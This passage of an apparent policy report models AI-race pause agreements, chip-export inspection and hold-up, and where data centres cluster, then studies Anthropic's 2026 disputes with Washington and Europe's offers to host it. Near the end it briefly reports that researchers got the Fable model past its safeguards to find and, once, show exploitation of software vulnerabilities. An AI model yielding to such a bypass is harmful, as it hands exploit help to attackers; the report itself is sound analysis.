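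In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the two agree on one transfer every few periods. If a run of bad luck for the leader closes the gap, the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the agreement ends even though both sides kept it.

Stafford and Trager find that cash payments can also sustain a bargain when discoveries are rare, since the leader will then need to keep paying for a long time. Such bargains break down when progress is fast. Stafford and Trager derive some of these results by numerical search instead of proof, and they leave out investment in safety.

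A state that stops receiving knowledge keeps what it has already learned, but a firm that stops receiving chips falls behind as its hardware ages. Trading chips instead of knowledge would therefore strengthen the supplier's threat to cut off the recipient, but weaken the recipient's threat to proceed without the supplier. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps to the agreement because of the recipient's threat.

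### Growing compute and the agreement clock

The conditions for keeping an agreement can also change while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that are considering a joint pause in AI development. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. Each then decides whether to pause or advance in secret. If inspectors find a secret advance early enough, the other country can resume development before it loses its position.

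Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. The other country detects a secret advance in time with probability *q*, and both then race, so the expected payoff from advancing secretly is *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*). Pausing is at least as good if *q* is at least about 32%. Inspectors produce findings at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one finding in a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach the threshold, *mw* must be at least 0.383.

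Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5 compared with racing, so neither country will accept more than about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.9 months long.

The window is the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. It starts at 12 months, but both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year of full compliance and to 5.7 months after two years. Cooperation is no longer possible after month 18.9, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

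| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

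Safety research helps the agreement last because it makes a joint pause less dangerous, so both countries have more to lose if the agreement breaks down. The last row is the most troubling because the countries with the strongest reason to make such a deal may be close rivals.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative and the payoffs uncalibrated. The dates also depend on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In his main example, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first. Detection good enough to deter a breakout would still miss 68% of any that occurred. The model covers one review at a time, without renewals or false findings. Gan expects renewals to make cooperation easier and false findings to make it harder.

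Growing compute could also raise a firm's gain from cheating. Suppose the gain in the first example starts at 2 and doubles every two years while the other values stay the same. The required detection probability rises from 11% to 22% after two years, 44% after four and 89% after six. Soon afterwards it passes 100%, and no inspection can deter cheating. These figures are also too low, because they assume that the agreement continues forever. If both sides can predict when deterrence will fail, the agreement could unravel long before then.

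But newer chips also make continued access more valuable. If *c* − *n* grows as fast as *d* − *c*, the required detection probability does not rise. A state should therefore worry most about a recipient that already has enough chips for the forbidden project and would gain little from further deliveries.

### When the race may end at any time

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND research institute, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more sceptical about what repetition can achieve. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work, carefully or at an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but imposes a risk on both.

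In a single round, the outcome depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than the harm from the shared risk. If it is, both countries accelerate even though both would prefer mutual care, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is larger, mutual care is an equilibrium even without repetition. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, so each country will hold back only if it believes the other will.

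In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, so the chance that it does not arrive works like a discount factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 20 and the shared risk costs 5. In each round without AGI, a country earns 3 if both are careful, 1 if both accelerate, and 5 if it accelerates alone. If both countries follow a permanent trigger strategy, in which any acceleration leads both to accelerate in every later round, mutual care holds only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 32%.

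The threat of future punishment therefore weakens as AGI approaches, which is when restraint matters most. Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI arriving is constant and leave a changing chance to future work. Restraint also becomes harder over time in Gan's model, though cheaper monitoring can slow that change. But monitoring can't restore the force of a threat when both sides expect their dealings to end.

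Abraham and colleagues assume each country knows all of the other's choices, so they do not calculate how much detection an agreement needs, but they stress that punishment requires detection. In their view, countries will keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's commitments.

### When one party is a firm

All four models concern two states or blocs.

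| Model | How a violation comes to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | After a delay, during which the violator gets ahead | An unrestricted race |
| Stafford and Trager | The other state sees it, or in one extension only an accident reveals it | A permanent race |
| Gan | Through findings that arrive at random | The other country may resume development |
| Abraham and colleagues | Each country sees the other's choice | Permanent acceleration |

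Firms have only a background role. Stafford and Trager say a state's research can include the work of private companies whose technology the state can access more easily than its rival can, for instance because of export controls. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do.

In these models, each side deters the other by threatening a race that would hurt both. A state that supplies a firm with chips can instead threaten to stop deliveries and sell the chips to someone else. The state would lose little by doing so, especially in a shortage, which makes the threat believable. But a firm has reason to expect leniency if the state depends on it, as the United States may depend on G42 because of Emirati investment.

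Fear of catastrophe also restrains a firm less. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher chance of disaster makes cheating less attractive because the cheater shares the harm. But a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, and most of the damage would fall on other people. A state can partly correct for this by requiring the firm to post a bond or carry insurance.

A firm's patience can also change suddenly. Its owners may sell it, or a funding round may fail, and a new manager may care only about the next two years. An agreement that relies on future deliveries should therefore let the state inspect more often when control of the firm changes or its finances worsen.

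### Chips that cannot be called back

In the model so far, a firm caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement the following year. In reality, it would still have the chips. An exporting state can refuse spare parts and new deliveries, but it would need the host government's help to remove hardware from a foreign data centre.

Suppose a firm has just received all its chips and can run them without inspection after the state cuts it off, earning 5 a year until they wear out and 1 a year from then on. Without false alarms, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 11% to 24% if the chips last three more years, and to 61% if they last five. If they last six, even certain detection is not enough. AI chips probably last three to five years.

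Staged delivery reduces the problem. If the chips last five years and the state replaces a fifth of them each year, a firm that loses its supply has four fifths of its chips in the following year, three fifths in the year after, and so on. The required detection probability falls from 61% to about 17%. (These figures assume that a chip is equally useful until the day it fails.)

A developer may need a large cluster all at once to train a competitive model, and staged deliveries don't provide one. Staging also protects the state only while more deliveries are to come. After the last delivery, the state needs something else to withhold, such as a bond that it returns when the chips have worn out.

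A renewable licence built into the chip would go further, bringing the required detection probability back towards 11%, because a firm that failed an inspection would lose the use of its chips almost immediately. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, each set of rules on the chip's guarantee processor expires after a fixed time, and the chip needs a newly signed set to keep working normally. A firm that failed an inspection would not be given the new set.

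Expiring licences make false alarms more harmful, however, because a mistaken report could stop a whole data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could instead revert to a more restrictive baseline that would still allow any sufficiently small computation and might allow most uses other than AI research. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

States can already get a similar result by renting out computing power instead of exporting chips, because a cloud company can end a customer's access in minutes. Stafford and Trager mention this kind of arrangement, in which a leader lets a laggard use a technology without handing it over. Renting requires the recipient to trust a foreign provider with its data and business, which governments that want their own AI capacity are reluctant to do.

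### Holding the state to its terms

The more easily the state can switch off the chips, the more it can demand from the firm in return for leaving them on. Suppose that to join the agreement, the firm must build a data centre that costs 12 and has no other use. Over time, complying with the original terms is worth 20 more to the firm than going without the state's chips, so building the data centre leaves it 8 better off. Once the data centre is built, the state can add conditions that cost the firm almost 2 a year, or almost 20 in total, and the firm will still accept them because leaving would be slightly worse. The firm then ends up about 12 worse off than if it had never built the data centre.

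A firm that expects this hold-up will not build, or it will build less and keep alternatives available. The state then loses a willing buyer and the chance to inspect it. Committed developers may be the first to leave, since a firm that plans to cheat doesn't intend to comply with the new conditions.

Repeated play can restrain the state too. Suppose it faces the same payoffs as the firm: 3 a year if it keeps its word, 5 in a year when it squeezes the firm, and 1 a year after firms stop investing. Everyone can see new licence terms, so detection is certain, and the state keeps its word if its discount factor is at least 0.5. A government that expects to stay in office, with a discount factor of 0.9, easily meets this condition. If it sees a 50% chance that its successor will change the policy anyway, its discount factor falls to 0.45, which is too low.

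The state's restraint also depends on other firms refusing to deal with it if it exploits one of them. In the chip shortage of 2026, they have little reason to refuse, since a firm that walks away loses its chips to the next buyer in the queue. Firms are therefore most exposed to hold-up during a shortage, when the state has the most leverage over them.

The July 2026 demand that G42 become an American company or reapply for its exemption shows that a hold-up can be hard to recognise. The demand came after G42 had invested, as in the example, but it came with licence-free access that G42 had not had before, so the company may still have been better off.

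A state can limit its own freedom by promising that chips already delivered will keep the terms under which it sold them, or by agreeing to compensate the firm if the state ends the agreement without a proven violation. It could also let an arbitrator outside its control decide whether a violation occurred. Aarne and Petrie describe a technical way to limit the state, a "ratchet" under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to let owners refuse updates.

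A ratchet would also prevent the state from tightening the rules when researchers discover a new danger, and owners could refuse updates that fix security flaws. Dividing the power to renew licences among several governments avoids this, but it creates new ways to apply pressure. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three governments and a majority rule, two could collude and make demands of the third.

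An outside supplier protects the firm from hold-up more simply, but it reduces the state's leverage over the firm. If the firm can get 2 a year elsewhere instead of 1, the state can extract at most 1 a year from it instead of 2. The detection probability needed to keep the firm honest also rises from 11% to 22%, so a state that wants to leave its partners with an alternative has to pay for better inspections.

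## How suppliers and buyers can end up in one host country

A firm that can move to another country has less to fear from a government that changes its terms, but how well it would do in the new country depends on who else has moved there. Cheap land and mild laws are of little use to the firm if no supplier ships chips to the country and no inspectors work there.

### Why firms follow each other

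Firms in a compute-access agreement can share the cost of inspection. Inspection involves keeping a register of the chips, training auditors and running the servers that check where the chips are, and much of this work costs about as much for one data centre as for ten. A firm therefore pays less for inspection in a country where other firms already share these costs than it would as the first firm in a new country.

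Audits also become more useful as more suppliers accept them. If two exporting states trust the same auditors, a firm can buy chips from both after a single audit. But vetting a foreign country's auditors takes work, and an exporting state is unlikely to do it for a country with only one customer.

Power, capital and staff also draw data centres together. A utility has more reason to build a high-voltage line for a cluster of data centres than for one. Banks lend more readily against a building that another tenant could take over, and engineers are more willing to move to a city with a second employer. Suppliers benefit too, because one export control officer can visit ten sites in one country far more often than ten sites in ten countries.

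### Ten firms and two countries

Suppose ten firms each choose between country A and country B (the numbers are invented). Before inspection costs, a site is worth 6 a year to a firm in A and 7 a year in B, where power is cheaper. Each country's inspection system costs 20 a year, and the firms there split the bill equally. A firm that makes no deal gets 0.

Each firm keeps 4 if all ten choose A, after paying 2 for inspection, and 5 if all ten choose B. Every firm would prefer that all ten choose B, but both outcomes are stable. A firm that left A on its own would pay the whole inspection cost of 20 in B and end up with −13.

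| Firms in B | Each firm in A keeps | Each firm in B keeps | Who gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | Nobody |
| 3 | 3.14 | 0.33 | Firms in B |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2 | Firms in either country |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Firms in A |
| 10 | – | 5 | Nobody |

If the ten firms are split evenly between A and B, a firm in A can raise its payoff from 2 to 3.67 by becoming the sixth firm in B. Inspection then becomes more expensive for the four firms left in A, so they move too. Economists call this process tipping. If B starts with three or fewer firms, they leave for A instead, and all ten end up in the worse country. If B starts with four, the outcome depends on who moves first.

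The even split is also wasteful. Two inspection systems cost 40, and the ten firms keep 25 in total, compared with 40 if all are in A and 50 if all are in B.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled choices of this kind in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Some prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Eventually, a chance run of arrivals gives one technology such a large lead that everyone who arrives afterward chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer its rival. The technology they settle on may be the worse of the two.

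Host countries could gain a lead in the same way. Suppose A has inspectors ready before B does and pays the whole inspection bill until five firms have arrived. The sixth firm can then keep 2.67 in A or lose 13 in B, so it chooses A, and so does every firm after it. Each of the ten firms ends up with 4, when each would have kept 5 if all had chosen B.

Arthur's adopters consider only what they would get on arrival. A firm planning a data centre also tries to guess where others will build, so a believable announcement could bring all ten firms to B even after a few sites have opened in A. An exporting state could make that announcement by naming the countries it will ship chips to freely for the next ten years. But the United States has changed its export rules so often since January 2025 that firms would have reason to doubt such an announcement from it.

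### Winning over suppliers and buyers

A new host also has to attract suppliers and buyers at once, though each group would rather wait for the other. Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien analysed this problem for online matchmakers in *Chicken & Egg* (2003). In one solution, which they call "divide and conquer", the matchmaker subsidises one group to join and recovers the money from the other group or from fees on deals between them.

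Suppose two suppliers would each have to spend 6 to open an export compliance office in a country, and each would earn 1 from every buyer there. Ten buyers would each spend 3 to move there and gain 2 from every supplier in the country. If everyone comes, each supplier nets 4 and each buyer nets 1. If nobody is there yet, a supplier that came alone would lose 6 and a buyer that came alone would lose 3, so nobody wants to move first.

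The host can break the deadlock by paying for both suppliers' offices, which costs 12, whereas paying the buyers to come first would cost 30. The suppliers then risk nothing by coming, and the buyers follow because each gains 1 whatever the other buyers do. The host can later recover its 12 by taxing the suppliers' combined earnings of 20, which leaves each supplier with the same 4 as if it had paid for its own office. The tax does not deter suppliers, because they owe nothing if the buyers don't come.

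A host country that wants chips has to win over the exporting government as well as the manufacturer. The UAE's long effort to satisfy Washington fits this pattern, although the country had other reasons to seek American favour.

### What the host can charge

Once all ten firms are in B, its government can raise the power tariff, add a tax or demand access to customers' data. Before any such change, each firm keeps 5. A firm would get −14 if it moved to A alone and 0 if it left the deal, so B can take up to 5 from each firm, or 50 in total. If all ten can move to A together, each would keep 4 there, so B can take only 1 from each.

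| Firms that can move together | What each would keep in A | Most that B can charge each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |

Firms could prepare for this by agreeing to leave together if the host breaks its terms. But each would be tempted to stay in return for a private discount, and competition authorities might object to the agreement.

A rival host can have the same effect without any agreement among the firms. If A promises that no firm will ever pay more than 2 for inspection, a firm can move there alone and keep 4. The promise costs A nothing if all ten firms come, because each firm's share is then 2, but if only one comes, A pays the remaining 18.

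Mutual recognition of audits also limits what the host can charge. Suppose one system costing 20 covers both countries, so that a firm pays 2 wherever it builds. A firm that moved to A alone would then keep 4, so B could charge no more than 1. Partial recognition may have much less effect. If 15 of the 20 pays for work that both countries accept, and each country needs another 5 for its own inspectors, a firm that moves to A alone pays 6.5 and loses 0.5, so B can still charge each firm 5.

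The host also gains power over suppliers. If all the exported chips are in B and its government stops admitting inspectors, the supplying state can respond only by cutting off every firm there, including the honest ones. That would hurt the supplying state's own exporters, so B might expect that state to tolerate weaker inspections.

Anton Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, sees host leverage as an opportunity for smaller democracies. He argues that a country able to take 10% of the world's inference compute (the chips that run finished models for users) offline could raise prices everywhere, and compares it to the oil exporters of OPEC. The interruption might do more harm than the higher prices. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about inputs such as rare minerals, which buyers cannot do without but could easily pay more for, because they account for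 so little of a product's cost. A host that switched off its data centres would also give every other firm a reason to build elsewhere, so it could probably carry out the threat only once.

### Where the computing is

The United States has about 54% of the world's computing capacity, according to a 2025 estimate by Synergy Research Group. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Akimitsu calculates 1,410 for cloud companies, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for the advanced packaging that AI chips need. If the index were calculated for countries, the American share alone would contribute 2,916. Computing therefore seems to be more concentrated by country than by cloud company, but much less concentrated than the manufacture of the chips.

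A government can regulate what happens inside data centres in its country (the territorial principle) and can give orders to its own companies abroad (the nationality principle). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often these principles give different governments authority over the same data centre. It catalogues 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. It counts a company as an operator if the company runs the site or provides cloud services from it.

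| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of these projects, but they run the big ones. Combining the two estimates suggests that about 76% of the world's capacity is either in the United States or run by American companies. This figure is very rough because Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing power and include projects not yet built. Their data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements, and probably omit much of China's capacity. The unidentified operators add more uncertainty. If all of them were American, American companies' share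 of investment outside the United States would be 84% instead of 48%.

American and Chinese operators rarely work in the same country. Richardson and colleagues found both in only five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. In 26 countries, the only identified operators with recorded investment were American, and in eight they were Chinese. Tipping could produce this pattern, since a country whose engineers know one company's systems is easier for that company to serve. Politics could produce it just as well, and the data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

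In the ten-firm example, a firm that moves from B to A has to deal with a new government. In practice, if Amazon or Microsoft runs the data centre in both countries, the firm still has to deal with the US government. Richardson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about governments that pay for local data centres to gain independence and then hire an American company to run them. American jurisdiction does not guarantee control, though, because control also depends on the company's cooperation and on what the host government allows.

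### What keeps firms apart

The more firms already share a country's inspection bill, the less each saves when another joins. Suppose there are 100 firms, half of which value country A at 7 and country B at 6, while the other half value A at 6 and B at 7, and inspection costs a total of 20 in each country that hosts any firms. If each firm goes to the country it prefers, 50 firms split each bill and every firm keeps 6.6. If all 100 go to B, those that prefer B keep 6.8 and the others keep 5.8, for a lower average of 6.3. With only ten firms, divided the same way, each would keep 3 if they went to separate countries, but an average of 4.5 if they shared one. A single host is therefore more likely when few firms take part in an agreement, or when inspection is expensive compared with the value of the chips.

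Power is a harder limit, because utilities can rarely connect a large data centre quickly. Suppose B's grid has room for only six of the original ten firms. If six go to B, each keeps 3.67, and the four in A keep 1 each. Each firm would keep 4 if all ten were in A, but no firm in B will leave alone, because it would keep only 2 as the fifth firm in A. Everyone can therefore end up worse off if a country with good sites but a small grid fills up first. Developers can partly avoid the limit by building their own power supply, and Leicht advises countries that want data centres to allow private gas turbines and small nuclear reactors.

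Many governments want computing at home even if it costs more. India's data-centre policy and the European Commission's AI plans both present domestic facilities as a matter of national control. But the preference must be strong to outweigh the cost of separate inspections. If three of the ten firms serve A's government and the other seven are in B, the three stay in A only if a site there is worth at least 11.2 to them, almost twice the original 6.

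A supplying state may also limit how much goes to one country, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done with its 7% ceiling for firms building in middle-group countries. In the example, a limit of five firms per country would force the even split, and the firms would keep half as much as they could if they were all in B. The supplier would no longer depend on one host. The firms would gain less protection, because both countries would be full. A firm in B that disliked new terms could not move to A, so B could charge it up to 3.

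Developers can spread their chips over several sites. If every firm puts half its chips in each country and pays its share of both inspection bills, each keeps 2.5 and still has a working site if it loses the other. But each firm would rather put all its chips in B, where it could keep 5, and let the other nine pay for A's inspectors. If they all reason this way, nobody pays for A's inspectors and the alternative to B disappears. A supplier that wants two hosts may therefore have to pay for the second set of inspectors itself.

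### Europe's offers to Anthropic

In 2026 politicians in Germany and Austria proposed that Europe offer a home to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The proposals followed a dispute over military contracts, from which Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses of Claude: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed on 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would have the company designated a supply chain risk, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). President Trump also told government agencies to stop using its services.

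Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left most customers unaffected. DW's *AI* (2026) reports that the company said in court that the blacklisting could cost it several billion dollars.

Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to suggest a base for Anthropic in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich. He saw a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" for Europe. Under his proposal, European investors, including pension funds, would provide capital, and the Commission and leading member states would guarantee to work with the company. Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, told DW that he would be very happy to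 see Anthropic in Europe but that a move could endanger its contracts and access to funding. He preferred a joint laboratory that would give European researchers a reason not to leave for the United States.

Leicht, writing about a week after Hegseth's announcement, argued that Europe lacked the compute and capital Anthropic would need to move there. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online on a 2.2-gigawatt campus, along with capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre deal. Europe's public AI supercomputers had about 57,000 accelerators altogether. A planned 1-gigawatt site in France had only a preliminary agreement, and the EU's "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI, and moving would mean restarting that process on a smaller stock exchange.

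The chip comparison somewhat exaggerates Europe's shortage because it counts different kinds of chip as equal and compares one company's supply with Europe's public machines, leaving out its private data centres. But American companies run many of those data centres, so Washington could pressure them. Leicht also doubted that Anthropic could keep its American chips after leaving, because the US government could restrict a foreign company's remote access to them.

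In the ten-firm example, a firm moves alone only if the new host pays for what the firm used to share. Anthropic could easily have afforded its own inspectors, but in America it shared a supply of chips, power and investors. The German proposal addressed the investors but did not specify where the chips and electricity would come from.

Leicht thought that even making the offer publicly could backfire, because Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid retaliation. He proposed instead that allied democracies use government contracts, lower taxes, looser copyright rules and faster permits to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business. A country that hosts part of a developer's operations could enforce a contract for access to the developer's models by threatening to stop the local data centre. Leicht expected cooperation among the allies to be difficult,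 since all would have to contribute but only some would get the data centres and the tax revenue, so he suggested sharing the revenue.

### The June order and the Austrian letter

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two days later, the European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

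Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then asked the Commission to explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) reports that he offered legal certainty, market access, capital and shared values, but did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, an ownership stake or something else. His letter apparently did not offer chips or power.

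The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the plan unrealistic, partly because Anthropic is more patriotic than Europeans assume and partly because the Trump administration might retaliate. It argues that Europe has some leverage because American developers need European revenue to pay for training and data centres. European companies could also run Chinese models on their own hardware, but they would depend on Beijing to keep releasing good ones.

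Both politicians anticipated such objections. Mieves told DW that his plan had little chance of working, but that Europe needed radical proposals if it did not want to leave AI to the United States and China. Pröll wrote in his letter, quoted by Euronext, that "the real question is not whether it is easy." Mediafax's *Austria vrea să aducă în Europa una dintre cele mai puternice companii* reports that he also argued Anthropic's presence would attract talent, keep capital in Europe and help set standards without replacing European developers.

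These are reasons to want Anthropic in Europe, but the June order suggests its presence might not secure access. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", so an American company with a data centre in Munich would have had to turn away German users there. Germany could have shut the site in protest, as Leicht's argument about enforcing contracts suggests. That would have punished Anthropic for obeying an order it could not legally refuse, but it might still have helped indirectly by making such orders more expensive for an American company and giving it more reason to fight them.

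The US government withdrew the order after 18 days. It had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users worldwide began to regain access the next day.

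Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. These promises include pre-release testing, which is missing from the published chip rules and deals. In exchange, the government gave Anthropic permission to serve foreign users, including its own foreign staff, rather than access to chips.

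Whether this was hold-up is debatable. The government imposed the order three days after the models' release, once Anthropic had spent the money to develop them, and the company accepted new duties to get its customers back. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which suggests the order was out of proportion to the danger. But the company ran those tests itself, and it took the bypass seriously enough to build a new filter. Some of the cooperation had also begun long before June.

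OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the White House's request, it limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, but said this should not become the long-term default, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Two of the leading American developers therefore faced similar demands within weeks of each other. In the ten-firm example, this is when they would threaten to leave together, but no other country had enough chips to host either developer.

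The European proposals probably did not end the order. By the time The Next Web reported Pröll's letter on 29 June, Anthropic and the government had been negotiating for two weeks and had already restored some access. The Commission's talks with Washington might have mattered more, though nothing published links them to the decision.

Restored access removed the most urgent reason for Austria's plan. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but that the agency was still waiting for it on 1 July, when the Commission said it would "intensify" talks with the company. Two weeks later, the privacy association IAPP reports, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on AI suppliers.

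Anthropic remained in the United States and took its dispute to American courts. A federal judge in California ruled during the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law concerns the company's conduct, though they did not doubt its good intentions. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

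The location model would have predicted that Anthropic would stay, since neither proposal included the inputs it would lose by leaving. This supports the model only weakly, because patriotism, the share sale and fear of retaliation would each also lead Anthropic to stay. It would be a stronger test if a host offered a developer enough chips and power to match its American sites.
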